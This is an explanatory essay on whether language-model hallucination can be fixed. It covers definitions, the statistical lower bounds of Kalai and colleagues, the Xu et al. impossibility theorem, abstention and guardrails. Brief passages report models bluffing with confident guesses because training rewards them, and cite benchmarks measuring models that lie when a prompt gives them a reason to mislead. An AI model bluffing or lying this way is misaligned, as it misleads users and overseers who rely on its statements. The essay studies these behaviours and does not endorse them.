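# Is Hallucination a Fixable Defect of Language Models? Fixes in the Model and Guardrails Around It

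## What is a hallucination, and what would count as fixing it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it is plausible and the model presents it as true. Developers have reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. Some people see them as a defect of training that better training will remove, while others think they are inherent in the technology, so a model will always need search engines, checkers and filters around it.

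*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. None of the three searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. Any of the invented titles would suit a machine-learning researcher, so the wording would not alert a reader to the error. When asked to give Kalai's birthday only if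 it knew it, another DeepSeek model, V3, gave three different dates in three attempts.

### Errors about a text and errors about the world

Machine translation researchers used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the sentence being translated, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Summarisation researchers then extended the word to any claim that the source document did not support, whether or not the claim was true. The broader sense, a false statement about the world, spread as models grew more capable and people began to ask them questions without supplying a document.

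Both senses are still used, and they are usually called intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a document that the user supplied. An extrinsic one contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the dissertation titles do. As an example of the intrinsic kind, Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7, although the question contained everything needed to answer it. Laboratories test for the two kinds separately. For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, has one evaluation for factual hallucinations and another for input hallucinations, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

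Researchers have not settled which outputs count as hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word for output that departs from the model's training data or its input, and calling other false statements failures of factuality. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it a year later where the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination by their definition, because it agrees with the training data. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games really were in Paris.

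If a hallucination is any plausible falsehood presented as true, both answers are hallucinations. The answer "Tokyo" misleads the reader whatever its cause, and the answer "Paris" misreports what the document says. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a model cannot learn about the Paris games from text written before them.

Liu and colleagues try to settle such cases by requiring three things before an answer is called a hallucination: a reference world that fixes what is true, a statement of which parts of it the model has access to, and a rule for conflicts between sources. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address contradicts the passage but is right about the real world. A claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little unless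 we know which source the testers checked the answers against. Different kinds of hallucination also improve at different speeds. In tests on artificial worlds such as chess positions and computer terminals, *HalluWorld* (2026) found that frontier models make almost no mistakes about what they directly observe, but still go wrong when they must remember earlier observations or predict what will happen next.

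Hallucinating is different from lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the philosophers' definition of lying, which is stating something you believe to be false and intending the hearer to accept it. Testing for this requires comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states when simply asked. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers to plain questions, and the lying rate as the share of wrong answers when the prompt gives the model a reason to mislead, such as a product to sell. Nothing suggests that the three chatbots had learned Kalai's real title and withheld it.

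Bad reasoning is harder to separate from hallucination. Liu and colleagues use the example of an agent, a model that acts on web pages. The agent has hallucinated if it reports clicking a Submit button that does not exist, but it has planned badly if it sees the page correctly and chooses a poor action. This distinction works well enough for agents, but the miscounted Ds are both a failure of procedure and a false statement. It therefore seems better to treat bad reasoning as one possible cause of hallucination than as a separate category.

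Liu and colleagues would also exclude bluffing, where a model is uncertain but training has rewarded it for sounding sure. This is hard to accept, because their own formal definition counts any output that contains a false claim, including a bluffed birthday. Kalai and colleagues also think rewarded guessing is the reason hallucinations persist.

The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word "hallucination" humanises software and passes off plain errors as quirks. One alternative is "confabulation", which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. That covers the three birthdays, but not a popular misconception that a model picked up in training and repeats every time. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and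 Slater proposed "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. Using that term assumes an answer to the open question of whether anything inside a model tracks truth. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, and it at least leaves the cause open.

### How a model comes to answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a huge amount of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. This produces a base model, which continues any text in the manner of the texts it was trained on. It learns spelling, the capital of France and what dissertation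 titles sound like by the same procedure.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it sample conversations to imitate, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and reward the answers that score well, which adjusts the weights further. This stage can teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, or to guess if guesses receive higher rewards.

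After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. When the model answers from its weights alone, without search or documents, it is answering closed-book. It can be right, be wrong or abstain, which means declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the Kalai paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

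So the newer model made about a third as many false statements as o4-mini, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time, with 26 wrong answers against 22 right. Ranking the two models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

A model needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right in order to abstain at the right moments. The model is calibrated if that estimate matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Calibration alone does not prevent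 false answers, because the model must also abstain when its confidence is low.

### Where a remedy can sit

A developer who wants the dissertation question to stop producing invented titles can intervene in five places.

| Place | What changes | The dissertation question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Training data, examples or rewards | The model recalls the title, or has learned to admit that it does not know |
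| Reasoning at answer time | How much the model works through before it answers | The model drafts a title, finds no support for it and withdraws it |
| Tools | Access to search, databases or a calculator | The model looks up the library record |
| Product layer | Standing instructions, filters, a second model as checker | A filter blocks a title that it cannot match to a record |
| Human review | Who reads the answer before anyone relies on it | A librarian corrects the title |

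A source fix changes what the trained model itself does, and it holds with no tool, filter or special instruction present. A compensating guardrail is anything around the model that prevents, catches or corrects an error the model would still make alone. Changes to the weights can therefore be source fixes, while tools, the product layer and human review are guardrails. The basic check is to remove the guardrails and ask the model again, though laboratories need more careful tests.

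The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "reasoning systems" that spend extra computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. One such system, DeepSeek-R1, correctly counts one D in DEEPSEEK by spelling out the word. Models that don't do this have difficulty partly because they receive the word in chunks, D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. R1 learned to spell things out in training and needs no outside help to do it, so this is a source fix, though it makes answers longer. It would be a guardrail if an outside program ran an unchanged model ten times and kept the most common answer. But R1 also wrongly placed Kalai's dissertation at Harvard. Spelling out a word recovers information that is already in the prompt, but no similar procedure recovers a dissertation title that the weights do not hold.

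Abstention can be either a source fix or a guardrail. If a model has learned to decline when it is unsure, that is a source fix for hallucination, even though, as Bang and colleagues observe, it adds no knowledge. Liu and colleagues add that an agent that fails to detect the Submit button may honestly report that it is unsure how to go on, but the payment still does not go through. That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but the agent has not said anything false. If the model says "I don't know" only because the product's instructions tell it to, theAbstention is a guardrail, and sometimes a weak one, as with the birthday prompt, which contained such an instruction.

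People can also make the opposite mistake and classify search as a fix in the model. A developer may well change the model's weights by training it to search better, but the benefit disappears when the model has no connection to a search tool. Search therefore remains a guardrail for closed-book errors, which a model makes when it answers without looking anything up.

None of this makes guardrails inferior. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. The update discusses these safeguards as protection against misuse, but the same reasoning applies to hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, similarly compares the training data, the training process and the downstream checks to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has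 holes, and a falsehood reaches the reader where the holes line up.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

People who call hallucination inherent in language models may be making any of three claims.

The existence claim is that every model makes errors on some input. The forced-rate claim is that the training data set a minimum error rate. For instance, Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear there only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The no-remedy claim is that no change of training or design can bring errors down to a tolerable level. This last claim matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but it is also the vaguest, because the tolerable error rate depends on the use and is far higher for a quiz than for a pharmacy.

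Even if every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, the problem may still have a remedy. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that any language model errs on infinitely many inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one of them negligible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) likewise studies idealised generators that never stop making errors, but make them so rarely that their share of the output can be zero. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate for base models, but it may not be permanent, because post-training can move a model away from the conditions under which it holds.

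Much of the dispute treats the three as one. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, restates a 2024 theorem by Xu and colleagues that, for any computable model, one can construct a computable set of correct answers that the model fails to match somewhere. He concludes from this that better training cannot eradicate hallucination and that outside safeguards are indispensable. The first conclusion follows only if "eradicate" means removing every error on every conceivable input. The second depends on how often models hallucinate, which the theorem does not establish. Shao writes that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token, and calls them structurally inevitable because of gaps in the training data, the training process and the downstream checks. Those gaps explain why some falsehoods get through, but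 not how many. The same essay cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented, on topics with a broad scientific consensus.

OpenAI argues, too quickly, that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining refutes the no-remedy claim as worded, but so does a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. A useful version of the claim has to specify how many refusals people will tolerate, as well as how many falsehoods.

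## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text. But Kalai and colleagues argue that cleaning the data would not be enough to cure hallucination, because a base model trained only on true sentences would still write false ones. Their proof is the main support for the forced-rate claim.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the problem with a made-up sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" predicts well, since people do write such sentences. But if the same program generates whole sentences, it will combine names, dishes, places and days in ways that are typical of real text but almost always untrue.

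Kalai and Vempala point out that their statistical argument does not depend on models writing one token at a time. The training score of a document is the sum of the scores of its tokens, so training on the next token amounts to training on whole documents. The argument therefore applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, although a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

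A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. But both are very bad at predicting unseen text, which is what pretraining rewards. A model that matched the true distribution of text exactly would also make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. So the proof has to show that a good but imperfect predictor makes errors.

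### From writing to classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. A program must say whether a plausible piece of text is valid or contains an error. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. For example, "Greetings" and "There are 2 D's in LADDER" are valid, while "Greatings" and "There is 1 G in CAT" are errors. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" is also valid, because abstaining is not an error.

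Any base model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every piece of text. The tester counts the model as answering yes when that probability is above a chosen threshold. The proof uses a threshold of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This is the probability each error would have if the model wrote only errors, all equally often. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

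The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 in a revised form. There, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that for any base model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model's output is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong under the threshold rule. |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

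The factor of two arises because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test. A model accepts an error as valid only if it would write that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted error is more than twice as common in the model's writing as in the test.

The model can also fail by rejecting valid texts. Suppose the valid texts below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of what the model writes also lies below the threshold. There are only |V| valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes. That share is very small, so nearly all of the 30% must be errors.

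We can check the bound on a person whom the training data never mention. With no information about the person, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. δ is zero because no date is above the threshold in either the model's output or the training text. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

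### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

If δ were large, the bound would guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small because it usually scores a model by cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the real text.

Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text above the threshold by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If these texts make up 60% of real text but only 50% of the model's output, δ is 0.1, and raising the factor slightly above one lowers the loss. The size of δ is the rate at which the loss initially changes as the factor moves away from one. As long as δ is not zero, this simple adjustment would improve the model, and a network flexible enough to make it should end up doing so.

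A model can have a small δ without knowing much. For example, a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. When δ is large, errors are no longer guaranteed, but the model may still make them. If it always answers "1 March" for the person it has never read about, δ is almost certainly one and the answer is almost certainly wrong. If it always abstains where the training text would give a date, δ is also one, but the model is never wrong.

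The evidence that real base models are calibrated in this way is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala note that their result concerns the information in free writing, not multiple-choice answers. People can word one fact in so many ways that measuring this kind of calibration in a real model may be intractable.

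This calibration is different from the kind that helps a model abstain. A model may estimate correctly that it has a 1/365 chance of naming the right birthday. A base model will name a date anyway, because the text it imitates continues with a date. An assistant with the same estimate can decline to answer. That estimate is just as accurate, but the assistant's output no longer matches the training text, so δ is large.

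### Facts without a pattern

Calculating an error rate from the theorem requires knowing how often the model misclassifies. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a minimum error rate more directly for one important case. They distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, such as who ate what on Tuesday. Reading what one person ate does not help a model determine what anyone else ate.

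For arbitrary facts, the important quantity is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from the same source never appeared in the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. It works because an item removed at random from the sample will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once.

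Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99% probability, a model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate of at least this estimate minus three corrections. One is the model's miscalibration, and another shrinks as the data grow. The third is 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. It is negligible for lunches because so many false combinations are possible. For birthdays, the ratio is 1/364 and the correction is 0.82, so the bound is useless unless more than 82% of the facts appear only once.

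The later theorem fits birthdays much better. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and they allow for prompts and abstentions. They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

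Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers that are missing from the data. One can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training, so the model can get them right only by luck, whatever it has learned.

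Adding examples of people admitting ignorance to the training text does not solve this. In the theorem, each question has a fixed chance of being answered "I don't know" in the text, whether or not the model has seen the answer elsewhere. A calibrated model reproduces that chance, so it is no more likely to say "I don't know" when it hasn't seen the answer.

A calibrated model can come close to this minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise guesses at random. With enough data, its error rate is roughly the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum much further for calibrated models in general.

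### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are about such people, here 20%, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. If the other 8,000 statements cover 1,000 people, with eight statements each, then two-thirds of the 3,000 people appear only once, but the singleton rate is still 20%.

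An ideal model could memorise all 3,000 birthdays, including those of the 2,000 people who appear once, so its errors would concern only people who do not appear in the data at all. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about such people. If the questions follow the same distribution, the model has to guess about 20% of the time. 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong, so its error rate is just under 20%.

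With a sample this small, 20% is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 0.90 when N is 10,000, far more than the singleton rate. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the term falls to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18% if δ is zero. The real figure also depends on whom users ask about. It will be lower if they mostly ask about celebrities, and higher if they ask about people whose only public record is an obituary.

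More training data can lower the singleton rate, the share of all statements that appear only once, because popular facts are mentioned more often as the data grows. This can happen even if a constant fraction of entities still appears exactly once, a pattern Kalai and Vempala observe in many large collections. They also mention that developers remove duplicates from training data, which can leave a repeated fact with a single appearance.

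The theory correctly separates some easy facts from hard ones. Training text mentions national capitals often, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Harder facts, such as ordinary people's birthdays and the details of town meetings, may appear only once.

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears on web pages, CVs and publication servers and in other people's bibliographies. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala conclude that pretraining does not make these errors statistically inevitable, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Even a database built only from the training data could help. Errors about the title of Kalai's dissertation may well be of this kind,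 since academics tend to list their dissertations in several public places.

### Misfits, hard problems and bad data

The comparison with classification also covers errors unrelated to rare facts, such as those that occur because a model's type cannot represent the rule it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases its prediction depends only on the words "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a model that uses more of the sentence can distinguish the two cases.

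They also attribute letter-counting errors to a poor fit. DeepSeek-R1 overcame these errors by learning to spell words out, so other hallucinations with the same cause may also be fixable in the model itself.

Kalai and colleagues name three further causes. Some problems are too hard to compute. If a cipher is secure, no efficient program can do better than guess the message, so a model asked to decrypt it will probably be wrong unless it abstains. Other errors come from questions unlike those in the training text. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer wrongly because its training text contained few questions of this form. Models also copy mistakes from their data. Cleaner data would reduce these mistakes, and post-training already reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

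The singleton argument also does not apply to answers that contradict a document in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make such errors, because one could in principle check each answer against the document and discard any that contradict it.

### The 2026 refinement

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no prompts. A model innovates, in their terms, if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability of those statements. Since the framework assumes that all the training data are true, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability.

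Their explanation is that a model can either spread its probability over many statements unseen in training or concentrate it on a few. If it spreads the probability, most of the probability goes to falsehoods, because most unseen statements are false. If it concentrates the probability, it will almost certainly do so on false statements, because it has no information about which unseen statements are true. In a world with a million true statements among 365 million plausible ones, the theorem gives a 90% probability that at least 97% of the model's unseen statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Bad calibration therefore helps only if it stops the model from producing unseen statements.

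Das and Srivastava also show when the older bound becomes vacuous, meaning that it no longer guarantees any hallucination. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound relies mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Its error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound becomes vacuous once that number exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of true ones. In the example, this happens after about 365 documents. The older bound therefore left open the possibility that a large enough training set would eliminate hallucination.

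Kalai and Vempala's stronger version avoids this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in the source. But it still guarantees nothing if we require too small a chance of failure, which in the example means below about 0.55%.

The new bound, based on missing mass, does not need the additional assumption and does not weaken as the training set grows. But it divides the missing mass by one more than the maximum number of true statements. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% gives a minimum hallucination rate of about 0.00002%, and even slight miscalibration would cancel that minimum. So the bound supports the claim that hallucination exists, but not that it is common. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. That is true in their framework, but more data may still make a model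 innovate less.

The experiments used very simple models that predict a word from the few words before it. When these models were trained on 2,350 customer reviews, their hallucination rates, as judged by one person and four language models, closely tracked their innovation rates. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so a "hallucination" was a text that did not pass for a review, which is quite different from a plausible false claim.

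Das and Srivastava also repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns on 10,000 biographical records. Every new record the models produced was false, as one would expect when the records have so little structure. The models that took more preceding words into account rarely produced new records.

### What the argument assumes

All these minimum rates depend on unseen facts being hard to predict. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their bound weakens if many people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. Many real facts are partly predictable. A model that has read where someone grew up can often guess which language they speak, even if no text mentions it.

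The assumption is less plausible in *Innovation*, where it covers every statement absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic from their set of arbitrary facts. If unseen sums were as arbitrary as unseen birthdays, a model could get a new sum right only by luck, yet models can learn to add. The theorem is therefore informative about facts that cannot be worked out, but it does not show that new statements in general are mostly false.

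The minimum is probably too low because the analysis also leaves out errors in real training data, the many ways people word the same fact, and questions users ask that are unlike the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each to cause more hallucinations.

The Is-It-Valid test classifies texts only by the probability that the model would write them, so a model might fail the test and still contain other information about which statements are true. The theorem does not exclude this, and post-training could use such information if it exists.

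The bounds do not set a minimum error rate for finished assistants, mainly because post-training rewards good answers rather than matching the training text, so nothing keeps δ close to zero. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini also suggest that an assistant's error rate is not tied to how much it knows. But if a birthday was never in its training data, an assistant without outside help can reliably do no more than say it does not know.

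## Do impossibility theorems show that hallucination cannot be removed?

Post-training can bring a model's error rate below the minimum for base models, but other theorems seem to apply even after post-training, because they assume almost nothing about how a model is trained. The best known is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which concludes that no architecture, training method or prompt can eliminate hallucination from a language model.

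### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues work in a simplified world where every input has exactly one correct output. A function f gives that output, and f is computable, which means some program could work it out for any input in finite time. A language model is also a computable function from inputs to outputs. As it trains, it passes through a series of states, one before it has seen any examples and one after each example. By their definition, the model hallucinates if, in every one of these states, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

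This definition covers much more than plausible falsehoods. A model counts as hallucinating if its output differs from the correct answer on even one of infinitely many inputs, and that output need not be plausible, confident or even false. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to whether a shark is a fish or a mammal is "Fish." On a strict reading, "A shark is a fish" would be a hallucination because its wording is different.

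The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list every training state of every model down the side of a table and every input along the top. They then invent a world whose correct answers contradict the entries on the diagonal. Here is a version with three models, three questions and three possible answers:

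| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **blue** | red | red |
| Model 2 | blue | **green** | red |
| Model 3 | green | green | **red** |
| Correct answer in the invented world | green | red | blue |

Each correct answer is the colour after the one in bold, in the order blue, green, red and back to blue. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. The full table has infinitely many rows and columns, and the same construction makes every model wrong on at least one question. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to question *n* differ from the answers of all the first *n* models. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and so on.

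The argument applies to any list of models that a program could produce, including a list of all polynomial-time models, which include the existing ones. It also applies to any single model, because the model's training states form such a list. Xu and colleagues infer that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, since a model that checks itself is still a computable model.

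The proof takes the models as given, then constructs a world in which they give wrong answers. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the proof can use a world in which the capital is Lyon. The correct answers in that world are computable, so some other program gets them all right, but that program fails in a different world. The theorem rules out a training procedure that succeeds in every computable world. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one, but this does not show that people ask the questions on which a given model fails.

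Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that the definition requires a model to identify the whole target function. This is a much stronger requirement than producing valid statements, so impossibility is much easier to prove. For example, a model given a finite run of 0s and 1s cannot be sure of predicting the next digit if that digit could be either.

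Xu and colleagues also name real problems that are too hard for certain models. Listing all strings of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet takes exponential time, and no program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. These problems limit what a model can work out, but a model that cannot solve a problem can output "I don't know" instead. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch like any other.

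Models' everyday errors also look quite different from the ones in the proof. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that nobody could satisfy. The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of these requests and refused 31%. Larger models were better at recognising theoretically impossible requests, but hardly better at avoiding software packages that do not exist. One model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable weights) accepted every request for a nonexistent package in two popular programming ecosystems. Checking whether a package exists is computationally trivial, since a program only has to look it up in a registry.

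### Infinitely many errors that users hardly ever meet

Suzuki and colleagues argue that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible, but they first strengthen the negative result. They construct a single world in which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs, and they allow a question to have several acceptable answers. They then prove that even in such a world, training can make the probability of an error as small as we like.

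The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but those questions make up only about one in a million queries.

The positive result assumes that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there is enough data. The amount needed depends on the distribution, which nobody knows exactly. Suzuki and colleagues can give a figure in advance only if they know something about how long the inputs tend to be.

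Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorizes the questions and answers from its training data. It repeats the stored answer when a question recurs and otherwise returns a blank. With enough data, it will already have stored nearly every question that a user asks. But the amount required grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. They also show that no other method does much better in the worst case unless we assume something about how the answers are related.

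The theorem shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors users meet, which must come from the data or the algorithm. It does not predict that hallucination will become negligible in practice. When a birthday appears once or never in the training text, for example, the problem is a lack of data, which the theorem does not solve.

The proof counts a blank as an error unless a blank is an acceptable answer, but in ordinary terms a blank is an abstention. Since the program stores only acceptable answers, it never states a falsehood, however little data it has, and more data only makes it answer more often.

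### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues use a similar system, a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator, to reply to those who call hallucination inevitable. The system answers a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, works out well-formed calculations such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, it never hallucinates.

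This passage's opening claim, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", is slightly stronger than what Kalai and colleagues prove. Their bound applies only to base models that are well calibrated and have facts left to learn. The claim also does not mean that useful assistants have stopped hallucinating.

The fixed-list system can do almost none of what people use language models for. It cannot summarise a letter, translate a sentence or answer a question worded differently from the one on its list. The calculator lets it answer infinitely many questions, but only because arithmetic, unlike most subjects, has rules that are right in every case.

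*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines coverage, the size of the class of inputs on which a system that never hallucinates can guarantee a correct answer instead of an abstention. The note treats this as a problem of separating sets. In computability theory, there are sets of yes-or-no questions for which no program can correctly separate all the questions whose answer is yes from all those whose answer is no. A program that always responds and never errs must abstain on some of these questions.

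For ordinary factual questions, how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers, or 39 of every 75. A model whose confidence separated them better would lose fewer, and none of the theorems discussed here determines how good that separation can become.

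Models will always need to abstain on some questions. In OpenAI's companion article, Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or how well it searches and reasons.

### Validity against breadth

Researchers have also studied whether a model must become narrow to avoid falsehoods. This work begins with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), which sets up a game between an opponent and a generator. The opponent picks a language, which here means any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string that belongs to the language and that the opponent has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether it is right.

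Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that a learner in this position often cannot identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generating strings from it is easier. For any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some generator eventually stops producing invalid strings.

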